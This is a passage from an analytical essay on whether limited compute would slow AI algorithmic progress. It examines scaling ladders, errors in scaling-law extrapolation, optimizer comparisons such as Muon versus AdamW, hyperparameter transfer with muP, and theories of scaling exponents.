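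Later results make model size look like a weaker explanation for this. *DAPO* (2025) started from a base model with 32 billion parameters and reached 30% with a standard recipe and 50% with an improved one, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to repeat DeepSeek's work, lists three models with 7 billion parameters that reached between 36.7% and 56.4% by reinforcement learning from a base model. The 32-billion-parameter model also needs about as much computation per token as DeepSeek's large model, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

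Some gains reported for small models have not held up when re-tested. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested several published methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that most gave no meaningful improvement. One method had reported gains of 10–15%, but in the re-test they were indistinguishable from noise. Only one method's gains held up across benchmarks.

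So a laboratory would have needed a fairly capable model to discover reasoning training, but not the largest one. The test can also take little additional compute, because researchers can reuse an existing base model and run only the reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter results don't show whether anyone would have kept improving the recipe without already knowing that it worked in a bigger model.

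### Small tests that fail for other reasons

Poor tuning could also explain why some ideas seem to work only at scale. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with many different hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training). Small models were much more sensitive to these settings. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% came close to the best possible loss in the smallest models, against 28.1% in models with 134 million parameters.

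This can make a crossover appear where none exists. Suppose a researcher tries four random settings for a new idea at each model size. The chance that at least one is close to the best setting is 28% at 4 million parameters and 73% at 134 million. Compared with an old method that others have tuned for years, the new idea will often lose in the small model and do well in the larger one, even if its true advantage is the same in both.

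Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on whether a Transformer should normalise its internal values before or after each main calculation, a question the field had taken nearly three years to settle. An influential 2019 study had favoured normalising afterwards for translation with plenty of data. The team trained about 1,500 models at three sizes, the largest with 134 million parameters, using roughly the compute needed to train five models with a billion parameters each. Normalising beforehand, the field's eventual choice, was easier to tune and improved faster with size. The result isn't conclusive, because when the team let each design have its own loss floor, the extended curves suggested that normalising afterwards would eventually perform better.

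They also knew the right answer in advance, just as Gundlach and colleagues knew which two designs to compare when they used tiny runs to find that the LSTM scaled worse.

Searching blindly, without that knowledge, would take a lot of compute but would not be hopeless. The final LSTM experiments took at most 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP, even if all eight chips ran at peak speed for the full three days. A single run of 10^25 FLOP takes as much compute as 38,000 such comparisons. If chance made one in a hundred useless ideas look good, the laboratory would have about 380 false leads, and testing each with a hundred times more compute would take about another 10^25 FLOP. Inventing, coding and tuning 38,000 designs would be the greater burden, but that kind of labour is plentiful in the software-only scenario.

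In the revised version of *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, the Chicago team (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent ideas in smaller experiments, and says that "compute-dependent" refers to where the benefits are largest. This is much weaker than the claim the argument needs, which is that the largest gains can be found only at frontier compute.

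### Ideas that nobody scaled up

All of these histories have a serious flaw, because they include only ideas that survived their early tests. Suppose that half of all good ideas are crossovers. If laboratories drop whatever loses in small models, almost none of the crossovers will appear in the record, which will look much as it would if they didn't exist. Developers also seldom publish their failures. DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, R1, is an exception and describes two approaches that the team tried and abandoned early on. But a list of abandoned approaches doesn't show which of them would have worked at a larger size.

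The better of two training choices can change with scale. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to repeat a limited set of training text. In a model with 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24. In a model with 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss by a clear margin. This crossover is easy to detect because testing both sizes takes little compute. The worrying crossovers are those that happen between the largest scale researchers can test and the frontier.

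Sanderson and colleagues provide only weak evidence for crossovers. They tested multi-query attention and sparse attention, two ideas they call compute-dependent, in models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Multi-query attention's gain rose from 0.67 to 0.93 and sparse attention's from 0.52 to 0.96, which could suggest that both become useful at larger scales. But the gains from the supposedly compute-independent ideas fell. Layer normalisation went from 1.84 to 1.42, and the three such ideas combined went from 3.48 to 1.80. A likely reason that all these gains moved towards 1 is that both sizes trained for the same number of steps, so the larger model's loss was still falling quickly at the end, and a given difference in loss corresponded to fewer steps. The results are also inconsistent, because sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model,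 which by the paper's definition should mean a gain above 1.

Two other kinds of evidence could reveal ideas that fail in small tests but would succeed in larger ones. First, as the usual test size grows, old failures should start to succeed when researchers retry them. Mixture-of-experts is partly such a case, but if these ideas were very common, there should be a steady stream of such cases. Second, a laboratory could run a random sample of its rejected ideas at a larger size. Running 100 of them at a thousandth of frontier compute each would take a tenth as much compute as one frontier run. No developer seems to have published such a test, though it would be more informative than another dozen success stories.

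### Davidson and Josephson on scarce runs

That near-frontier runs are scarce when chips are fixed is just arithmetic. The dispute is over whether the scarcity matters.

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that near-frontier experiments have not been the bottleneck on progress in algorithms. For ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, progress should have slowed, but Davidson says it didn't.

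Josephson calls this a fair point but thinks it leaves out how much the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on a few hundred H100 chips is small next to the run that produced GPT-4, but enormous compared with what anyone could run a few years earlier. Josephson suspects such mid-sized runs, guided by taste and theory, are enough to identify promising compute-dependent ideas without constant frontier runs.

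Barnett's catalogue fits both accounts. Among ideas that needed a meaningful amount of compute, total compute per paper grew about 2.5-fold a year, so experiments got much bigger, as Josephson says. But training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, by an estimate Gundlach and colleagues cite. If both rates held for seven years, the compute behind a typical published idea would have fallen about thirtyfold relative to those models. This counts against the view that experiments must stay within some fixed distance of the frontier. The catalogue covers only published ideas that two open models adopted, so secret work at the largest companies could look different.

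Josephson's answer explains the past well, but if mid-sized runs are enough to spot the best ideas, the premise that researchers can't recognise them below frontier compute is false. A narrower worry about the future remains. Perhaps each idea becomes visible at some absolute amount of compute, and progress stayed fast because laboratories kept reaching new amounts. With fixed chips, they would stop reaching new amounts. Evidence from a decade in which compute grew enormously cannot rule this out.

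Davidson also partly answers this argument. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of model capability on the same chips. This should help with ideas such as reasoning training, which work only once a model is capable enough, but it would do little for an idea that needs a minimum number of parameters or tokens.

### Other routes to progress

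The claim that better researchers can't make up for a shortage of compute rests mainly on the view that machine learning is an empirical field, where people have to run an experiment to learn its result. One of Forethought's interviewees said experiments were already waiting in a queue for chips, so more researchers would mostly lengthen the queue. The case histories don't contain evidence of how far forecasting, theory and taste can shorten it.

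Davidson also objects that the argument assumes a shortage of large experiments would hold back all of AI research. He thinks several routes could lead to much better AI and that only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Researchers might extrapolate from small runs, design more informative experiments, build better software around existing models (often called scaffolding), or have models generate data that improves the next models.

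Barnett's catalogue shows that at least one such route exists. Nine of the 36 ideas needed negligible training compute. In most cases this was because they perform the same mathematical operations more efficiently, so nobody had to train a model to learn whether the result would be as good. Some briefly needed thousands of chips to check that the method worked across a large cluster.

The weakness in Davidson's point is that the available routes to progress may not yield large enough gains. Better use of hardware has a limit, since a laboratory whose chips run at 40% of their peak speed can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from running them faster. Scaffolding and better data may have higher limits, but nobody knows how high. Having several routes makes a complete halt unlikely but doesn't guarantee that progress will speed up.

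### How strong the premises are

The claim that the largest gains depend on scale is well supported for pretraining. It is also plausible for reasoning training, though nobody has measured it properly there. If the supply of chips is fixed, near-frontier runs will certainly be scarce.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that researchers can't recognise the best ideas below frontier compute. This is false as a general rule, because the Transformer and mixture-of-experts both beat their rivals with a fraction of the compute. It may still be true of some ideas that need a very capable model, and of an unknown number of discarded ideas that would have overtaken their rivals at larger scale. The recent histories also don't show that tiny runs are enough. Most of DeepSeek's 2024 ideas were tested with a tenth to a thirtieth of V3's compute, and only one with as little as a thousandth.

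The rest of the argument now depends on whether better researchers could manage with much less compute. The histories can't settle this, because they record what people with plenty of compute chose to do.

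## Extrapolating from small runs with scaling laws

Researchers can test how well small runs predict large ones by training models of several sizes, fitting a scaling law to the results and comparing its prediction with the result of a larger run. The prediction can fail because they measured the trend badly or because the trend changes at a size they haven't tried. Better researchers can fix the first problem with small runs alone, but discovering the second usually requires a larger run.

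### From small runs to a prediction

A scaling ladder is a series of models of increasing size that researchers train with the same recipe. To test an idea, they train one ladder with the old recipe and another with the new one. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) sets out the steps for people who want to propose changes to language model design. Its ladder has five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. Training once at every budget takes a total of 1.44 × 10^20 FLOP, and the largest run accounts for 69% of that.

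The next step is tuning, and Wang and colleagues offer three levels of effort. At the lowest, researchers copy the old recipe's best settings and train one model at each of five compute budgets. At the middle level, they train four to six model sizes per budget, giving larger models less text to keep compute constant. At the highest, they also search for the best learning rate and batch size (the amount of text a model processes between adjustments) for every model. Trying four values of each takes 320 to 480 runs in total.

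The researchers then fit a curve to the best losses, compare the two recipes and check the result in a larger model. For this check, Wang and colleagues train a billion-parameter model on about 150 billion tokens, which takes roughly 9 × 10^20 FLOP. The highest level of tuning uses at least ten times as much compute as that run, so it makes little sense for a final model of that size. It makes much more sense before a run of 10^25 FLOP, which uses about a thousand times as much compute as the whole search.

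### How small errors in the exponents grow

Suppose the old recipe's loss is E + a₁C^(-b₁) and the new recipe's is E + a₂C^(-b₂). Let C be the old recipe's compute, and let the new recipe reach the same loss with C/f(C). Then

a₁C^(-b₁) = a₂(C/f(C))^(-b₂)

and solving for the gain gives

f(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/b₂) × C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

The earlier formula for f(C) started from the new recipe's compute instead. The two versions give nearly the same growth when the exponents are close.

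If b₂ = 0.093 and b₁ = 0.090, which are close to the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues found for modern and retro Transformers, the power of C is about 0.032 and the gain grows by a factor of 1.45 over five orders of magnitude of compute. If b₁ is really 0.093, the gain stays constant. If it is 0.096, the gain falls to 0.69 of its starting value. An idea with a gain of 1.2 in the small models could therefore have a gain of 1.74, 1.2 or 0.83 in a run with 100,000 times as much compute, and in the last case the laboratory should have rejected it.

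If a researcher draws the line through two models whose compute differs by a factor of 100, an error of 1.4% in one model's loss above the floor shifts the exponent by 0.003. Poor tuning can easily cause a larger error. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that many papers had copied a learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe, and that correcting it made training a model with 100 million parameters up to twice as fast. Doubling compute lowers the loss above the floor by nearly 7%.

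The fitted exponent also depends on the choice of loss floor. Suppose the smaller model's loss is 2.0 above the true floor and a researcher sets the floor 0.06 too low. A true exponent of 0.093 then looks like 0.090. If the researcher makes the same mistake for both recipes, the gap between their exponents barely changes, which is a good reason to give both curves the same floor. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) does this by fitting the floor to the standard design and reusing it for every variant.

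Fitting over a wider range of compute makes the exponent less sensitive to an error in any one model, but only if the formula has the right shape. A common formula adds one term for model size to another for data. Wang and colleagues found that it fitted worst at the smallest and largest budgets, where errors distort an extrapolation most. A formula that let the two terms interact reduced the average error from about 0.5% to 0.1%.

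The usual measures of statistical confidence miss most of these problems. Gundlach and colleagues report 95% intervals of at most ±0.001 on their exponents, but they expect more error from tuning, the choice of floor and the data than from the fitting.

### The Kaplan rule and its correction

The best-known mistake in this field was about how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate, a result known as Chinchilla scaling. For a run of 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. The usual version of the Chinchilla rule, 20 tokens per parameter, gives about 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens. According to Lourie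 and colleagues, developers who followed Kaplan's rule trained several early language models on too little text.

Lourie and colleagues credit the diagnosis to two papers from 2024. Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to how researchers counted parameters, how long they took to raise the learning rate at the start of training and whether they retuned settings at each size. Pearce and Song showed that small models had distorted the result. A language model has a table that stores numbers for each word or word piece it knows, and Kaplan's count left this table out. The omission matters more in small models because the table makes up a larger share of their parameters. In the LSTM comparison, it holds nearly all of the 1.6 million parameters in the smallest Transformers and about 44% of the 29 million in the largest.

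Poor tuning may be a bigger problem than how parameters are counted. Lourie and colleagues got a reasonable scaling law with each of the six counting methods they tried, but poor tuning could hide the law completely.

Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute Kaplan's rule wastes, assuming that the Chinchilla curve is correct. It gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute used, relative to the Chinchilla optimum for the same loss |
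|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.01 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |
| 10^25 | 46 |

At 10^19 FLOP the mistake wasted almost no compute, so nobody would have noticed it from the loss of a single model. At 10^23 FLOP it wasted most of the compute. Researchers could have found it with far less compute than a frontier run by trying a different split between model size and amount of text at 10^21 FLOP. At that scale, a smaller model trained on more text would already have done as well with little more than half the compute.

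### Scaling ladders at AI companies

Companies rely on scaling ladders for everyday decisions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the one behind Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. The ladder ran from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. The team used it to test every change to the pretraining recipe, including data and numerical precision. For each change, they calculated the compute-equivalent gain over the old recipe at each size and treated anything below 5% as noise. They accepted a change only if it helped reliably across sizes and didn't harm stability or performance on other tests.

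Occasionally, the team combined many proposals and trained the next-largest model on the ladder. If the result matched the projection, the combination became the new baseline. This uses validation runs efficiently because one run can check ten ideas together, including their interactions, and the team needs to examine the ideas separately only if the result is disappointing.

Beam's final loss matched the prediction, but the last step, from the 6-billion-parameter model to Beam, was short. If both models get the same number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so Beam takes about 15 times as much compute. Over that range, an error of 0.003 in an exponent changes the predicted gain by only about 9%. Beam's success is therefore good evidence for checking recipes at a fifteenth of the full compute, but weaker evidence for checking them at a ten-thousandth.

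Reflection AI found little signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters, but Lourie and colleagues found scaling laws in models with as few as 4 million. They trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the fitted law on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64 they saw one that predicted poorly, and with 256 its predictions were accurate. The two results may therefore differ mostly because of tuning. Training 256 models with 4 million parameters takes about 1/64 as much compute as training one with 500 million. If labour is plentiful, as it would be with AI researchers, a thorough search in tiny models looks like a good use of compute.

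Carefully designed small runs can also reveal problems that appear at scale. The benefit of a data filter can fade with scale, so Reflection AI shrank the supply of text along with the model to avoid overrating filters. Beam went through its code data 2.3 times on average, so a model trained on a hundredth of the tokens would get a hundredth of the code and also go through it 2.3 times. A filter that leaves too little text then does badly in the small model too. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) describes a similar rule in the ladder for Microsoft's MAI-Base-2.

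### Predicting the loss of one recipe

Scaling laws work best when researchers keep the recipe fixed and predict only its loss. OpenAI did this in 2023, when it predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller runs. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) predict the loss throughout training. They found that the loss curves of different models have nearly the same shape after rescaling, if settings such as the learning rate are adjusted correctly for model size. Researchers can therefore use every measurement from a small run instead of only the last one.

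Bu and colleagues used models with 1.2 billion to 4.2 billion parameters to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout its training. This was a short extrapolation, since the 7-billion-parameter model takes only about three times as much compute as the 4.2-billion-parameter one if both get the same number of tokens per parameter.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. By that conversion, a 0.5% error in loss corresponds to about 10% of compute. A prediction with that error is accurate enough to plan a training run, and probably to notice a 1.2x improvement.

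Other predictions are much too rough for that. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a law to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters and predicts the losses of models with 60 million to 600 million. The paper calls the result a clean transfer, but the typical error is about 8% of the loss. That corresponds to a nearly fivefold error in compute, which would hide almost any improvement a laboratory is likely to find.

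Better analysis can reduce these errors without new runs. In Bu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter test, an earlier rescaling method had an average error of 1.06%, and their new method reduced it to 0.16%. Expressed in compute, the error fell from about 21% to 3%.

### Ranking two recipes

A laboratory can choose between two recipes without knowing exactly how good either will be, because the ranking is still right if both predictions are too high or too low by the same amount. But the difference between recipes is often small, and tuning mistakes usually affect one recipe more than the other, so the predicted ranking can be wrong.

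A new optimizer's advantage over the standard one, AdamW, can shrink as models grow. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while newer optimizers such as Muon treat a whole matrix of parameters as a unit. Several papers had claimed that new optimizers were twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives in models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with different amounts of data. After careful tuning, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The speed-up from Muon and a similar optimizer, Soap, fell to about 1.1 times in the largest models. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

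A laboratory that trusted this trend would have dropped Muon. However, Wen and colleagues had tuned the smaller models thoroughly but used a formula to choose settings for the largest. They describe checking that formula with a full search for AdamW, but not for Muon. Qiu and colleagues suspected that Muon's settings were the problem. They adjusted the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters from growing too large) as models got wider, using rules partly derived from theory. Muon's speed-up stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters with these rules, but quickly disappeared when the settings didn't change with size.

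Larger models alone wouldn't have settled the question. The 1.2-billion-parameter runs were a kind of validation run, and their result may have been wrong because the settings were badly chosen. A laboratory that tests an idea only once at large scale, with settings copied from small models, can make the same mistake at much greater expense.

Xin's experiments, on a single inexpensive GPU, show that poor tuning can even reverse a trend. Xin tested a change to Muon's weight decay in models with 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters. In the smallest model, the change appeared to reduce compute by a factor of 1.52 when both versions used the same settings, but by only 1.03 when each was tuned separately. As the models grew, the change's advantage in loss shrank by about a third with shared settings but grew by about 40% with separate tuning. Someone who saw only the shared-settings results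 would have concluded that the change helps less in larger models, when it may well help more. The larger two sizes had only one run per setting, so the growth could be partly noise.

Xin also tried to predict the best settings for the largest model from the two smaller ones, but the predictions were too high by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. The resulting loss of quality was more than a quarter of one version's tuned advantage and about two fifths of the other's. So a formula for choosing settings saves a lot of tuning, but when the expected gain is small, it makes sense to retune around its prediction.

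Later tests on larger models favour Muon but don't establish how large its advantage is. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares the two optimizers in a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, trained on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss even though it used batches twice as large, which usually means fewer updates to the model. This result is hard to reconcile with the prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters, but the design, data and batch sizes were all different. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon also kept its advantage per training step in models of 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters that work by gradually removing noise. But each step took longer, and during part of training AdamW reached the same loss in less time. A laboratory can measure the extra time per step by timing a few steps at full size,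 without finishing the run.

### Predicting abilities

A model's loss is easier to predict than what the model can do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on how task scores improve as loss falls. Only 39% of the cases closely followed a simple scaling law, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Predicting task scores can take little compute, but it is hard to know which tasks will follow the trend. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used a series of small models to predict the task scores of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which took less than 1% of the two larger models' combined training compute.

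More flexible methods can reduce prediction error. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the past results of openly published models and used it to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. This is probably accurate enough to plan a product, but it isn't accurate enough to choose between similar recipes. In the 1.2-billion-parameter models of Wen and colleagues, for example, the average scores for AdamW, Muon and a third optimizer were within half a percentage point of each other.

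Researchers can often compare losses instead of predicting task scores. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their designs differ. If a new design reaches every loss with less compute, a laboratory can adopt it without knowing which abilities it will have. This reasoning doesn't apply when the data changes, so series of small runs that measure only loss are least useful for testing data improvements, which may account for a large share of recent progress.

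Even with the same data, a lead in pretraining loss can disappear after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that once pretraining had used enough data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than models trained with Muon. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon at a lower ratio of tokens to parameters. A ladder that stops at the end of pretraining would miss this reversal. Fine-tuning the models on each rung could reveal it and takes little compute compared with pretraining.

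For reinforcement learning, researchers usually predict the share of problems that a model solves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve, which proved more stable than a power law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the initial pass rate, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the experiments behind this work took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The curve can distinguish a method that learns faster from one that eventually reaches a higher score, which an early comparison of scores could easily confuse.

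Unfortunately, the ceiling is also the hardest part to estimate. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the formula is approximately

R(C) − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B

We can therefore estimate only a combination of A and C_mid from early results. With B = 1, suppose that one method will eventually produce twice the gain of another but takes twice as much compute to get halfway. At a tenth of the weaker method's midpoint, their gains differ by only about 5%, which a little noise would hide.

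*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that performance usually levels off only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. It found that predictions for mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit, a very short extrapolation, but more variable for coding and planning. Reflection AI spent four weeks on reinforcement learning for Beam with about 10,500 chips, and the model was still improving at the end, so even a run of that size couldn't show where performance would level off.

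The curve also depends on the model. In the experiments on S-shaped curves, a larger mixture-of-experts model needed a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute to match a dense model with 8 billion parameters. A laboratory therefore can't predict a large model's results just by fitting the curve to a small one. It needs to learn how the fitted values of A, B and C_mid change with model size, which takes reinforcement learning runs at several sizes.

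### What only a larger run can show

Better researchers can greatly reduce the error from incomplete tuning. Lourie and colleagues estimate that this error is proportional to M^(-2/γ), where M is the number of random configurations tried and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters that matter. Running four times as many trials halves the error if four hyperparameters matter, and cuts it to a sixteenth if only one does. They also found that γ falls towards one as models grow, so it makes sense to do most of the searching in small models, where runs take less compute and good configurations are harder to find.

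Adding more small runs helps less with estimating the floor. Lourie and colleagues fitted several scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs, using models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near the data but gave very different floors. Far enough from the data, comparing two recipes amounts to comparing their estimated floors. Assuming that the recipes share a floor avoids some of this noise, but it may not be possible to test that assumption with small models.

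Ordinary noise is a smaller problem than it may seem. Suppose a laboratory measures an idea's gain at two sizes 100 times apart in compute, with a typical error of 5% each time. If the logarithm of the gain follows a straight line against the logarithm of compute, extrapolating to a target run with 100,000 times the compute of the larger test gives a typical error of about 23%. That is too large to judge an improvement of 1.2 times but small enough to judge one of 2 times. If the larger test instead uses a thousandth of the target's compute, the error falls to about 10%.

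The intermediate test also checks whether the line is straight. If the gain starts to shrink below the size of that test, the laboratory can see it, as researchers could have seen the disadvantage of Kaplan's rule at 10^21 FLOP. If the gain starts to shrink only above that size, adding more small runs won't reveal the change, because they will all fit the old trend. The laboratory then needs either a theory that predicts the change or a run large enough to show it.

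## What theory can predict before a run

Theory can replace a large run only if it gives the answer in advance, but much of deep learning theory explains results that experimenters already had. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) uses a theory of how Transformers learn to derive that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. In 2020, this derivation would have shown that Kaplan's rule was wrong. But Hoffmann and colleagues found the same answer by experiment in 2022, so the theory came too late to replace their runs.

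Explaining a result after the run is weaker evidence for a theory, because theorists who know the result can adjust their assumptions until they reach it. The evidence is much stronger if they fix the prediction before the run, or at least without using the results they want to predict.

### Choosing the settings of a large model

The clearest success is hyperparameter transfer, finding good settings for a large model by tuning a small one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) does this with maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules for changing settings such as the learning rate as a network gets wider. Width is how many numbers each layer uses to represent a token.

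The best learning rate normally changes with a network's width because the effect of each weight update grows with width. Each number that a layer computes is a sum of n terms, where n is the width. At the start of training the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Programmers compensate by making the initial weights smaller in wide networks. But a training update moves every weight in a direction that depends on the inputs, so the changes reinforce each other and their sum grows as n.

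A simple network shows the effect. Let its output be f(x) = (v·u)x, where u and v are lists of n weights. The entries of u are typically about 1 in size and those of v about 1/√n, which keeps v·u near 1 in size. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θu to v and θv to u, where θ depends on the error. The new output contains the term θ(u·u)x, and u·u is about n. With a width of 10,000, a single step therefore changes the output by about 10,000θx.

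Lowering the learning rate everywhere would prevent this, but the model would then hardly learn its word table, the numbers that represent each word in its vocabulary. Those numbers change by the same amount per step at any width, so they don't need a lower rate. μP has a separate rule for each kind of weight. With Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW builds, μP halves the learning rate of the hidden layers when the width doubles and keeps the word table's rate the same. In the simple network, the learning rate for v becomes 1/n, which cancels the factor of n in u·u. Every layer then changes by a similar amount per step at any width, and the best base learning rate does not change with width. When Yang and colleagues widened a small image classifier from 256 to 8,192, its best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten under the usual rules and stayed the same under μP.

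Tuning a small model in place of a large one saves a lot of compute. To tune BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, the team tried 256 combinations of settings in a model with 13 million. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, and the same search in BERT-large itself would have taken about 220 times as much. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, tuning a model 168 times smaller took 7% of the compute used for pretraining. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. Some of that improvement may come from differences in attention and numerical precision between the two models.

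### Where hyperparameter transfer fails

μP doesn't cover every setting. Yang and colleagues found that it doesn't work well for settings that mainly prevent a model from memorising its data, because their best values also depend on how much data there is. The best size for the initial weights didn't transfer well to deeper models either.

The theory behind μP also has a problem. It assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs better than the existing weights do, by a factor that grows as the square root of width. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured this factor while training language models and found that it soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks. After that, networks of different widths need updates of the same size relative to their weights, but μP prescribes smaller relative updates for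 wide networks.

The method still works because developers usually combine it with a form of weight decay that gradually cancels this part of the rule. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mostly makes the start of training gentler, and that a longer warmup (the period in which the learning rate rises from zero) can largely replace it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also reports that μP helps mainly early in training. So the theory predicted the right settings partly for the wrong reason. This matters little at sizes where people have checked the rule, but it makes the rule harder to trust at much larger sizes.

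Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025) extended the rules to depth, batch size and training length in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*. They found that at a fixed batch size, the best learning rate falls roughly with the square root of training length. Their rules let them tune a 50-million-parameter model and copy the settings to a run with 420 times as much compute.

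They also tried giving each type of component its own settings. This helped the small model as much as 2.3 times the training would have, but the large one only as much as 1.32 times. The team describes the decline as slow, but if it followed a straight line through those two points, the gain would disappear with another 20-fold increase in compute. They don't know whether the settings transferred imperfectly or the gain really shrinks in large models. Even with a good theory of settings, they had to train the larger model to learn how much the idea helped.

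*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) extends transfer to mixture-of-experts models with 51 million to 2 billion parameters. The rules cover changes in the number and size of the experts, but only if the fraction of experts active for each token stays the same. If one expert in four is active, each expert learns from about a quarter of the tokens, while the attention layers learn from all of them. Changing the fraction changes this balance, so a laboratory that wants a sparser model will probably have to tune the hyperparameters again.

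### Two theories of the scaling exponent

Good settings make a comparison between two designs fairer, but they don't reveal how the gain will change with compute. For that, a theory has to predict the scaling exponent.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, derive the exponent from the geometry of the data. They build on Sharma and Kaplan (2020), who proposed the idea in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. Suppose that the data vary in d independent ways, so that each example is a point in a d-dimensional space. With D examples, the distance from a new point to the nearest known one is typically proportional to D^(-1/d). If the right answer changes smoothly from point to point, the error falls as a power of that distance, often the fourth power:

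L(D) − E ∝ D^(-4/d)

If d is 40, the exponent is 0.1. A similar argument gives the same exponent for parameters, which the model uses to divide the space into smaller regions. The formula worked well on artificial data where Bahri and colleagues had chosen d. They describe the relationship as "less clear" on real image datasets.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from skills instead. They suppose that predicting text takes a long list of separate skills, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers, and that a model either has a skill or lacks it. The k-th most common skill is useful with a probability proportional to k^(-(α+1)), and models learn common skills first. Once a model has n skills, the remaining loss comes from all the rarer ones, whose probabilities add up to roughly a constant times n^(-α). If every skill takes the same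 number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and

L(N) − E ∝ N^(-α)

If every skill takes a fixed number of examples, the exponent for data is α/(α + 1).

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies they set so that α was 0.4. The loss fell roughly as predicted, with exponents of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, but the loss averaged over all of them fell smoothly. On real text, predictions for most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of in one jump, and *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

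### Can a new design change the exponent?

In their simplest forms, both theories imply that the exponent depends only on the data. A better network might learn each skill with half as many parameters, but that would give the same gain at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured different exponents for the Transformer and the LSTM on the same data, which doesn't fit this prediction. Either their LSTM was badly tuned or the theories leave something out.

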